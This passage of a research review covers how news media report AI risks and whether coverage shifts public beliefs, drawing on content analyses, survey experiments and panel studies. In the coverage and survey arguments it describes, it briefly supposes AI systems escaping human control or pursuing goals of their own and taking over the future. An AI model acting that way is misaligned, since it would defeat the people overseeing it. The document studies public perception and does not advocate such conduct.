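The number of articles about AI soared after ChatGPT's release. It is harder to establish how the release affected their tone, partly because most studies of the later coverage examined only headlines or parts of articles, as Vicsek and colleagues point out. Headline writers have reason to pick the most dramatic line in a story, so these studies may overstate how alarmed the coverage was. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023. The research found that reporters were fascinated by ChatGPT but more critical than earlier accounts of media hype had suggested. *Artificial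 Intelligence in 2024*, a thematic analysis, likewise concludes that established American media had moved beyond their early optimism.

### Which harms make the news?

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted the kinds of AI harm covered in English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024. They began with 1.2 million links to articles containing AI keywords. They kept only national news outlets with a political rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources, and dropped satirical and unreliable ones. Paywalls and dead links blocked about three-quarters of the remaining articles, leaving 42,853 from 27 countries.

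GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, selected the articles that described any effect of AI on people, good or bad, and then listed the harms each one mentioned. It found 47,731 harms in 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the harms into categories by hand and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4o then sorted the rest.

The model sorted much less reliably than the researchers. Its average F1 score on the hand-sorted sample was 0.60 out of 1. This score combines precision (how many of its labels are right) with recall (how many of the true cases it finds). The researchers therefore reported only the six of twelve categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases. They judged about 15% of its labels plainly wrong and many of its other disagreements with them defensible.

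| Type of risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job loss, election misinformation, damage to journalism | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, poor mental health, loss of human contact | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, sexual deepfakes, instructions for weapons | 8.3% |
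| Existential | Extinction, loss of control, AI that acts against human interests | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, carbon emissions, mining | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can report several harms. Sorting errors probably don't explain the large gaps, but they may explain the small one between content safety and existential risks. The broad conclusion also fits Lee and Park's *Framing Generative AI* (2026), which found that *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* discussed societal and economic impacts most often when they covered generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

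Existential risk is an even smaller part of AI news than the table shows, because the table's percentages leave out articles that reported no harm. Of the 42,853 articles the researchers collected, about 1,180 (2.8%) mentioned an existential risk. Their category is also broad, since it includes a loss of control that leads to war without ending humanity.

### Countries and political leanings

News outlets in all six regions covered societal risks most and legal risks second most. The share for societal risks was highest in Africa, at 55.6%. Existential risks appeared in 9.0% of the articles from Europe and the Middle East and 6.7% of those from North America, and Africa had the smallest share. Outlets in the Middle East wrote about content safety nearly twice as often as the global average.

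*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) shows differences between individual countries more clearly. It covers six countries and sorts risks by a different scheme. GPT-4o matched the human sorting much better this time, with an average F1 score of 0.90. Economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles that reported a harm, 37.3% of American ones and 25.1% of Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, appeared in 38.6% of Australian articles and 31.1% of American ones. Privacy and security was the only category in which the differences could easily have been due to chance.

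Both studies used only free articles in English, and the larger one included no Latin American countries. An English-language website in Israel is a poor guide to what most Israelis read, so the studies compare the countries' English-language outlets more than their publics.

Coverage of AI risk also varies with an outlet's political leaning. In the 27-country study, outlets on the left and right reported more risks than those rated least biased. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental risks much less often (0.7% against 2.4%). The sample contained very few articles from right-leaning outlets in Oceania; 23.1% of them mentioned existential risks, a percentage that would fit 3 out of 13.

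Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets can report the same category of risk but mean different things by it. In the United States, discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of right-leaning articles that reported a harm and 24.9% of left-leaning ones. Some right-leaning outlets complained that AI was skewed against conservatives, or that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. If the American parties take opposite sides on AI bias, much of the language they need will already be in this coverage.

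In coverage of AI safety, right-leaning outlets focused on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots' weak guardrails. This is surprising because Republicans are less worried about AI than Democrats in polls. Voters evidently don't just adopt the worries covered by the outlets friendliest to their party.

### Four narratives

Journalists also connect risks into larger narratives about what AI is and what people should do about it. In *Nature Human Behaviour*, Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024) identified four such narratives about generative AI. The University of Stuttgart's *New publication* (2024) summarises them.

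In the existential risk narrative, future AI may escape human control, with catastrophic results. In the accelerationist narrative, AI should be developed rapidly because it will help solve global problems and its risks are minimal. A third narrative focuses on immediate societal harms, such as deepfakes and environmental damage, and treats long-term dangers as speculation. In the balanced narrative, policies should address immediate and existential risks together.

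Suppose a company releases a model that writes software far better than its predecessor. Four reporters could cover the release accurately and still write different stories. One following the existential narrative would ask whether the model could help build successors that nobody can control. An accelerationist would write about the medicines and businesses it might make possible. A reporter concerned with immediate harms would interview junior programmers who can't find work, and one with the balanced view might ask what rules would protect those programmers and also keep later models under control.

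The researchers suspect that these narratives serve commercial, political, social or moral interests. According to the Hertie School, the researchers also warn that a dominant narrative can skew policy and research, often at the expense of marginalised people. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) dispute the related complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms.

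The counts of risks give only a rough idea of how common each narrative is, because an article can mention extinction in order to dismiss it, and one that mentions both kinds of risk isn't necessarily balanced. Still, immediate harms appear to get much more space than existential ones.

### Who gets quoted?

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) describes the AI debate as largely driven by events, with no election or parliamentary timetable to organise it. Reporters need a reason to write about AI at a particular time, and companies can provide one whenever they like by launching a product. Critics have fewer ways to create events, but an open letter gives reporters a date and a list of famous names, and a resignation gives them a person with a story. An algorithm that rejects mortgage applicants may produce no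 newsworthy event until someone sues or a journalist investigates.

Industry featured heavily in two studies of AI news coverage. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of coverage in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements, and 33% of the sources came from industry, compared with about 17% from academia. A later American study, *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024), found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles on AI from early 2024 worked in commercial technology. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. The two studies covered different countries and outlets, so comparing them doesn't show whether industry's share of sources grew.

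In 12,000 articles from 2025 analysed in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a report by the media-monitoring firm Carma, OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of individual AI companies and Anthropic 4%, although Anthropic promotes itself as the cautious one. These figures measure attention, though, and a company can be covered often without its views being reported. Zai and colleagues found that software overestimated politicians' part in the debate because it counted their names even when they weren't speaking.

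Vicsek and colleagues recorded who each article cited and what it emphasised. An article that cited several kinds of people appears in several rows of this table.

| Who the article cited | Articles | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current company or business people | 155 | 30.3% | 51.0% |
| Researchers and other experts outside companies | 134 | 34.3% | 43.3% |
| Former company employees | 32 | 56.3% | 31.3% |
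| Government officials and politicians | 35 | 62.9% | 14.3% |
| Activists | 8 | 87.5% | 12.5% |

University researchers were closer to company people than to activists, perhaps because many were describing systems they had built. Having a stake in the product mattered more than the type of employer. When everyone cited had such a stake, 71% of the articles emphasised benefits, compared with 12% when nobody did.

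That gap doesn't prove that sources determine a story's tone. A reporter covering a launch will naturally call the company, and one who already suspects harm will look for a critic. Journalists' own opinions can also affect the tone. Among articles that cited only people with a stake in the product, 38% of those in *The New York Times* still emphasised costs, compared with 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*. The difference came from critical opinions that the journalists added themselves.

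Former employees are valuable to reporters because they know the company from the inside and no longer have to defend it. They warn of different dangers. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her, criticizes present-day harms and corporate hype, while the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 warned of extinction.

### Is the coverage alarmist or promotional?

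Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* accuses journalists of inflating the fear of extinction. Its main example is *Time* magazine's June 2023 cover, "The End of Humanity". The essay traces such fears to two overlapping movements. The rationality movement, which grew up around the online forum LessWrong, tries to improve people's reasoning, and effective altruism tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. The essay argues that a few very rich donors, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, funded hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk, and that reporters who quote the warnings rarely mention this.

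Extinction appears in 2.8% of news articles about AI, so it does not dominate coverage. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, which covers 18,032 articles from 2022 to 2024, finds that portrayals of AI as having a mind of its own are present but not dominant.

However, a count of articles can understate how much readers see about existential risk, because it gives a magazine cover the same weight as a brief on an inside page. Freethink cites a *Guardian* writer who said that a piece on AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on its best cases. If every article that mentioned existential risk drew five times the usual audience, the 2.8% of articles that did so would account for about 12% of all reading about AI. That figure is only an illustration, because the multiplier comes from a single pair of articles, but even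 12% would be a small share. An average over nearly three years could also hide a few weeks in 2023 when far more articles mentioned extinction.

Counting risks can't settle the separate complaint about donors. Testing that complaint would mean checking how often stories about existential risk name the funders of the people they quote. A fair test would apply the same check to everyone else quoted, since readers may also need to know about a company executive's financial interest.

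Other critics think the coverage is too friendly to the industry. Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, argued this in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He cites a review of 30 studies that found largely positive evaluations of AI, and Canadian research that found very few critical voices in established media. *Freezing out* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) similarly describes mainstream coverage that appears to emphasise AI's economic potential over its downsides.

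The counts support this charge well for the years before ChatGPT. For later years, they support the part about sources better than the part about tone. Barakat's figures show that industry voices still dominated AI coverage in at least one major newspaper in 2024, but about half of the articles in which GPT-4o found any effect of AI reported a harm. The claim that journalists neglect present harms is mostly wrong about risk coverage, where privacy and discrimination each appeared nearly twice as often as existential risk, but it is right about the environment, which was hardly mentioned.

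Reporters hear from a narrow group of AI scientists. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* tracked the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and in the United States and found that news mentions were concentrated on very few of them. Eminent researchers do warn of extinction, as they did in the 2023 statement, and journalists had good reason to cover it. But readers who keep seeing the same names can't tell whether those scientists speak for their field.

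Both camps also tend to assume that industry voices are reassuring. That was reasonable in 2018, but company heads signed the 2023 statement, and in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. A story based only on his remarks would count as both industry-led and alarming. It could also promote his company, since readers who are warned that a product may become dangerously powerful also learn that it is powerful. Researchers will have to record what executives say, as well as how often reporters quote them, to separate promotion from alarm in 2026 coverage.

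## Does news coverage change what people believe about AI risk?

Reading news about AI's dangers changes what people tell surveyors, at least for a few minutes afterward. It is much less clear that months of ordinary news reading have the same effect. Experiments usually find effects, while panel studies find small ones or none.

### Do extinction headlines distract people from present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often complain that the warnings distract from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi call this the "distraction hypothesis", and in 2024 they tested it in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

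Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants at random into four groups. One read five headlines about AI as an existential risk, each with the opening lines of the story. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, another read five about its benefits, and the last read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but they had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across groups.

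If extinction talk distracts people, those who read the extinction headlines should rate present harms lower than those who read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi registered this prediction before collecting any data, as one of 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Even if the headlines affected nobody, 69 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four apparent effects by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5), so they corrected their results for the number of tests.

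| What people rated | Scale | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Clear of chance after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | February | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | June | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | June | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | Yes |
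| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | June | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | Just misses |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | No |

The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step and nobody else moving. That is a modest effect, but large for five headlines. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. This wording is vague, so some people may have come away thinking that AI could cause a catastrophe without thinking that it will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the ambiguity after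 February and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

There was no consistent sign that headlines about extinction distracted people from AI's present harms. In February, the headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing those harms. The only real evidence of distraction came in May, when people who had read about extinction expected present harms to have less impact. This result did not recur in a larger sample in June. The published significance level for June implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 on the ten-point scale. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

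These experiments tested individuals, but much of the argument about distraction concerns institutions. A survey respondent can give high scores to both extinction and biased hiring software, but a parliamentary committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, and a foundation that spends a million pounds on research into loss of control can't spend the same million on discrimination. Some critics also suspect that technology companies like talk of distant dangers because it draws attention away from problems with their current products. To test these claims, researchers would have to examine grants, hearings and laws from before and after extinction became a prominent subject. Hoes and Gilardi's results make it less plausible that distraction happens because voters stop caring about present harms and politicians follow them.

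### Whole articles and real news items

In May 2024, American researchers tested something longer than five headlines, using mock news articles of a little over 400 words. One article described how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. The other described harms in the same areas, such as growing surveillance and students who no longer learn to write. The researchers compared the readers of each article with people who had read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Their analysis covered 3,036 people from an online panel that matched the American population on age, sex, education, region and race.

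The alarming article changed people's expectations of AI's effects twice as much as the hopeful one did. On a seven-point scale from negative to positive, it lowered them by 0.80 points, while the hopeful article raised them by 0.40. The alarming article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and reduced people's trust in science to solve problems by 0.22, but the hopeful article did neither.

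The researchers called this a framing effect, but the two articles also made different factual claims. One said, for example, that students may stop learning to write. The experiment is therefore better evidence that news content can persuade people than that framing can.

The results also apply mainly to people who read carefully. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but could not apply that rule to the comparison group, which had no article to read. If impatient people hold different views about AI, removing them from only some groups could distort the comparison.

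The amount of exposure seems to matter. In an earlier American experiment that used one-sentence messages, support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw no message, 59% among those who read that AI could improve lives, and 55% among those who read that it could "spell the end of humanity".

Studies using mock articles don't show whether real news items have the same effect. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make existential risk better known, tested real items in a study described in its *Paper Summary*. It asked 500 American and Dutch people to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century and to estimate the percentage chance that AI would do so. Each person then read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fear of AI, and answered the questions again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. About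 40% of participants either named AI for the first time or moved it up their list.

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test with seven other news items, showing each one to 50 Americans. Depending on the item, the average estimate rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. An essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent believer in the danger of extinction from AI, raised the estimate most.

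Neither test had a control group that answered the same questions before and after an unrelated video, so nobody knows how much of the change came from the news. Participants had just answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction, which could have led them to put AI on their second list whatever they watched in between. They could also easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. Some people change their answers at random, and this could have inflated the measure of awareness, which counted everyone who moved AI up without subtracting those who moved it down.

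Trusted outlets may well be more persuasive, as the group also concluded, but its results don't establish this. Of the people who read an item from *The Economist*, 52% moved AI up their lists, compared with about 30% of those who saw one from Fox News, which fewer participants trusted. With 50 people in each group, that 22-point gap has a margin of error of about 19 points, and it is the widest gap among seven items. The items also differed in content and in whom they quoted.

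*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, reports another before-and-after test, which found no rise in concern about AI in general. In October 2025, researchers showed 403 Americans descriptions of 16 AI risks, from scams and job loss to superintelligence. Most participants had little room to become more worried, since 55% were already highly concerned about AI's effect on society. After almost three years of ChatGPT and news about it, they were probably also familiar with most of the risks. People in the Observatory's tests answered a narrower question about a danger that few of them had considered. Before they saw any news item, only about 7% in the first test and 12% in the second named AI as a possible cause of extinction.

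### What happens when people also hear the other side?

People in these experiments usually get one message with nothing to contradict it. AI Impacts, a research group, tried adding a reply. Its *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the arguments the group was interested in, with selected counterarguments. One argument is that people will build highly capable AI systems that pursue their own goals, that nobody will work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and that the systems will end up controlling the future. A counterargument is that AI may not tend to have harmful goals.

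*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an AI Impacts survey of how Americans respond to arguments for AI risk. The figures here come from an automated summary, PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. The whole survey covered about 570 people. When the arguments came with counterarguments, people lowered their estimate of the danger more often than they raised it. Without counterarguments, they raised it slightly more often than they lowered it, and the average rise was 1.3%. Estimates also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button.

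It is surprising that an argument that AI is dangerous could leave people less worried, even when followed by a counterargument. Readers may have given extra weight to the counterarguments because they came last. One reader of the results suggested adding an answer to each counterargument, which would help separate the effect of its strength from the effect of simply including one. AI Impacts called its work a "casual little survey", and the effects were small enough that they need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

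The most persuasive arguments were about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as change happening too fast or people acquiring catastrophic tools. Arguments about dangerous new AI agents came next, and the argument that experts are worried came last. This is a problem for open letters, which depend heavily on who signs them. A letter signed by famous scientists could still make many people aware of the danger by giving reporters a story, even if the signatures themselves persuade few readers.

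### Following readers over time

Outside experiments, people choose their own news and forget much of it. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of news under these conditions in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, which covers the Netherlands during ChatGPT's first year. A moral panic is a short period of intense, exaggerated public alarm about a supposed threat, and scholars have often blamed the news media for starting such panics. If ChatGPT caused one, both the coverage and the public should have become more negative, and people who saw more negative coverage should have become more negative themselves.

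Dubèl and colleagues surveyed the same Dutch adults about ChatGPT four times between January and October 2023, starting with 1,212 people and ending with 750. They also collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from major Dutch newspapers and news sites. To estimate how much of this coverage each person had seen, they multiplied the number of days a week the person read each outlet by the number of articles it had published on ChatGPT in the previous four weeks, then added up the results. If one paper had published 12 articles and another 20, someone who read the first five days a week and the second two days a week would score 5 × 12 + 2 × 20 = 100. The researchers then took the logarithm of the score so that a few very heavy readers would not dominate.

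Awareness of ChatGPT rose from 56% at the start of the year to 88% in the autumn, and news exposure predicted who had heard of it. Among people who had not, a statistical model predicted that 54% of those with high news exposure would learn about it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure.

But exposure did not predict what people thought of ChatGPT. Dubèl and colleagues used a language model to judge whether sentences about ChatGPT were positive, neutral or negative, and tested whether readers of more negative coverage came to expect worse effects on society. They took each person's previous answer into account to compare people who had started with similar views. They found no effect beyond what chance could produce. They also found no moral panic. Coverage did not become more negative overall, and people's expectations became slightly more positive over time.

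People may have briefly become more worried about ChatGPT around the time of the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT would make society worse) to 7 (it would make society better), the average was 3.58 in January and February, 3.32 in March and April, and 3.54 in July and August. But the survey asked this only of people who had heard of ChatGPT, and many had only recently heard of it, so the dip may reflect a change in who answered.

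The Dutch study is decent evidence that ordinary news reading did not have a large effect on attitudes to ChatGPT in 2023, but it could easily have missed a small one. The researchers knew which outlets people usually read but not which articles, and errors in measuring exposure tend to make a real effect look smaller. They also measured only the tone of sentences about ChatGPT, so if an article praised ChatGPT's writing but warned about loss of control over later systems, the measure would not capture the warning. If there was no panic, the study also can't show how news affects attitudes during one.

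Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found a relationship between news and attitudes in the United States before ChatGPT existed. They surveyed 1,936 adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. People who followed technology news almost every day became more supportive of AI than people who rarely did, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale after accounting for their earlier attitudes, politics, education and several other characteristics.

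If news coverage changed people's views of AI, it made them more positive. That would fit the coverage at the time, since 55% of the AI stories the researchers examined presented AI as progress and 33% presented it as a danger that could get out of hand. Their "loudness hypothesis" is that people move towards whichever message they encounter most often. If so, steady alarming coverage should make regular readers more negative. But people who follow technology news tend to like technology, and they may have been warming to AI for reasons unrelated to the news.

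Conversation had no clear effect on average, but its effect seemed to depend on what people watched and read. Among people who followed technology news closely, those who often talked about technology ended up more supportive of AI than those who never did (2.70 versus 2.36 on a scale from 0 to 4). Among keen viewers of science fiction, frequent talkers ended up much less supportive (1.77 versus 2.65), perhaps because people who talk about films mostly discuss the machines that kill. Adding these combinations to the model explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in attitudes, so they deserve little weight until another study replicates them.

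News was also far from the only source of people's ideas about AI. Brewer and colleagues asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 13% mentioned a danger, 11% science fiction and 9% progress, although the news covered progress more than danger. About 3% mentioned the end of the world or a takeover by AI.

### Why do experiments find more than panel studies?

Everyone in an experimental group sees the message, but in daily life many people never see it, and those who do may read only the headline. The results from mock articles also exclude people who skimmed them, while a newspaper's actual readership includes such people.

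People also see competing messages. Someone who reads a story about AI causing extinction may, on the same day, read another about AI in cancer research and use a chatbot to plan a holiday. AI Impacts found that adding counterarguments reversed the effect of its arguments, so a normal day's news could cancel much of the effect of a single story.

The Hoes and Gilardi study, the mock-article study and the Existential Risk Observatory's study all measured people's views straight after showing them the material, so we don't know what participants thought a month later. The Observatory says that, in earlier research, about half of such effects persisted. In Zaller's model, a recent consideration loses its extra weight as others crowd it out, so the effects almost certainly fade to some degree, but we don't know how quickly this happens with news about AI.

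People choose what they read, and this self-selection can weaken the effect of news or make that effect seem larger than it is. Someone who already fears AI may seek out alarming stories, which then do little to change her views. Experiments solve this problem by assigning stories at random, so that some people read stories they would never have chosen. But those people may be the easiest to persuade, and in real life the stories wouldn't reach them.

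An invented example shows how quickly these losses add up. Suppose a news story raises the share of its readers who think AI is dangerous by 5 percentage points. If 30% of the population reads it and 40% of the effect survives for a month, then the change in the whole population after a month is:

5 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.6 percentage points

Ordinary polls could not detect a change of 0.6 points. Each poll would need about 53,000 respondents to reduce the margin of error on the change between two polls to that size. An experiment that found a 5-point effect and a panel study that found no effect could therefore both be right.

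Repeated coverage would have a larger effect than a single story. Suppose a similar story appears every month, reaches 30% of people each time and has the same effect. Each story adds 1.5 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect carries over to the next month. The total levels off at 1.5 ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 2.5 points just after each story and falls to 1 point just before the next. That is far below the 14-point jump in concern in Pew's polls in 2023. If news caused most of that jump, it must have reached more people, changed their views more or had a longer-lasting effect than in this example.

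Panel studies may also underestimate the effect of news. They compare heavy readers with light readers, so they miss anything that affects both equally. If every outlet reports the same warning and readers repeat it to friends who never open a newspaper, the whole population may become more worried while the gap between heavy and light readers stays the same. Experiments can miss some of this effect too, because by 2024 people in Hoes and Gilardi's comparison group had probably already seen extinction headlines. The experiments therefore measured the effect of reading five more headlines rather than of first encountering the idea.

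The evidence suggests that single news stories have modest, short-lived effects on what people believe. The effect of years of coverage is harder to estimate because researchers can't randomly assign people to live without it.

### Should campaigners talk about extinction?

People who want stricter rules on AI disagree about which dangers to emphasise. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk about harms close to people's lives, such as losing a job or a child becoming attached to a chatbot. The researchers take extinction seriously but think that talking about it is a poor way to prevent it. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group.

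The argument is that governments respond more to the public when an issue ranks high among voters' concerns, that AI ranks low, and that warnings of extinction won't change this for three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so rapid progress in AI sounds unrealistic to them. And they engage more easily with information that connects to their own lives, which an AI takeover does not.

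A study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

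Other evidence supports this. In the Clearer Thinking survey, superintelligence came 13th among 16 concerns, while misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Hoes and Gilardi found that people thought present harms more likely than existential ones even after reading about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues note that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when stories appeared about Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

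The main weakness of the message test is that participants only predicted which message would move them, without having to act, and people can be wrong about that. The method also only ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked message might still work well on its own. A better test could use a petition like the one in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Researchers would learn much more about action than they can from a ranking if they randomly assigned people to read about jobs or extinction and then counted signatures.

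Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that left its user unsure of what was real, lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. A badly written message about extinction could have done the same to the score for existential risk.

Focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues cite give another reason for doubt. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message about jobs could therefore rank first and still lead people to retrain rather than contact their representative. The AI relationships theme also did poorly in the Clearer Thinking survey, coming 15th, although that survey did not ask about children specifically.

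We also can't tell from an average who becomes an activist. A movement can begin with a small number of very committed people, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger moved the existing AI safety community to act, though they think such people are unusual. They may be right, but a message that has no effect on 98% of people and leads the other 2% to spend their evenings working for a cause could be more useful to a campaign than one that everybody mildly likes.

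*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is a possible counterexample because it made the danger more prominent in American politics. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was less abstract, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Their answer is reasonable, but it suggests that extinction warnings could become more effective if an AI accident gave people something to picture.

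Some people object to frightening the public at all. In a discussion of the Existential Risk Observatory's first study, one reader said a campaign should not measure its success by how many people have a new nightmare. The Observatory replied that people can handle the emotion and have a right to know. That right to know also poses a problem for the concrete approach, because campaigners who worry mainly about extinction but talk only about jobs are withholding their main reason for concern.

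The choice of message may also affect which laws people demand. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will make AI a bigger political issue and create demand for measures against the larger risks too. But a government could respond to fear of unemployment with retraining grants, and to worry about children with age limits on chatbots. These might be good policies, but they wouldn't address loss of control.

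## What do social platforms and everyday talk add to the news?

Many people first hear about a warning on AI risk from someone who has already formed an opinion about it. A colleague sums up an article over lunch, or a video creator explains a scientist's claim and adds her own opinion. Researchers who count news articles, or ask people which outlets they read, miss most of this.

### The two-step flow

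The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues came across the influence of such people during the 1940 American presidential election, when they interviewed the same Ohio voters several times to find out how people make up their minds. Elihu Katz, who later worked with Lazarsfeld on the idea, recalls in *His Master's Voice* (2022) that few voters changed their minds, and that those who did credited other people as often as radio or newspapers.

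Lazarsfeld's team suspected that these influential people followed political news more closely than the people they influenced. This became the two-step flow hypothesis, which holds that news first reaches opinion leaders, who pass it on, with their own interpretation, to people who pay less attention. *The Two-Step Flow of Communication*, Katz's 1957 review, concludes that the follow-up studies largely supported the hypothesis.

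The 1940 evidence was weak because it relied on voters' own accounts of who had influenced them. In a later study in Decatur, Illinois, researchers asked people to name their conversation partners and then interviewed those partners too. In another study, researchers tracked how doctors in four Midwestern towns adopted a new antibiotic. Doctors usually first heard of the drug from a company salesman, then asked colleagues what they thought, and used a journal article to confirm their decision. People may similarly learn of a warning about AI risk from the news, then ask a friend whether to take it seriously.

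Katz later listed corrections to the original idea. Influence probably passes through more than two steps, people often swap the roles of leader and follower, and influence tends to come from equals rather than superiors. Opinion leaders can also lead resistance to a new idea. A colleague who dismisses a warning about extinction could therefore sway people more than the famous scientist who gave it. This would fit AI Impacts' finding that the least persuasive argument for AI risk was that experts are worried.

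### Who interprets AI risk now?

Video creators and podcasters do what Lazarsfeld's opinion leaders did, but for an audience of strangers. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how news articles, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit described language models in health. Software that scores writing style rated YouTube and TikTok as the most confident of the five. Their creators used more words like "definitely" and fewer like "perhaps", and often addressed the viewer as "you". This may make them more persuasive than a cautious news report, but the researchers measured only the words, not their effect on viewers.

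AI researchers can post warnings under their own names without going through a reporter, but they may still need reporters to reach people who don't follow them. Katz pointed out that even populist politicians who write directly to their followers rely on journalists to repeat their words. He considered it "still unclear" how the two-step flow works on social media. Some scholars think trends now start with bloggers and celebrities, while others think they still start with headlines that an attentive few pass on.

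People who work with AI may not discuss its risks at all with the friends and relatives whose opinions they seem well placed to shape. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports on 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals, held in 2021 and 2023. Many found it hard to explain their work to outsiders, so they left most of it out. One told her family, "I just sell data." Another let his relatives think of him as a software engineer, because several of his uncles were and he too spent all day on a laptop. A third said he stops listening when he hears words like "catastrophic".

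The interviewees were describing their jobs and had not been asked to warn their families. They were also more senior, and more active in AI networking, than most people in the field. Still, their accounts suggest that when families talk about AI, the best-informed person may make it sound more ordinary than the news does.

Few studies have measured whether talk changes views of AI. In the American panel study by Brewer and colleagues, talking about technology had no clear effect on average. Katz describes a national survey in which people who talked about politics held more opinions and understood opposing arguments better, but their own views were no more consistent.

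### How a danger grows or shrinks as people pass it on

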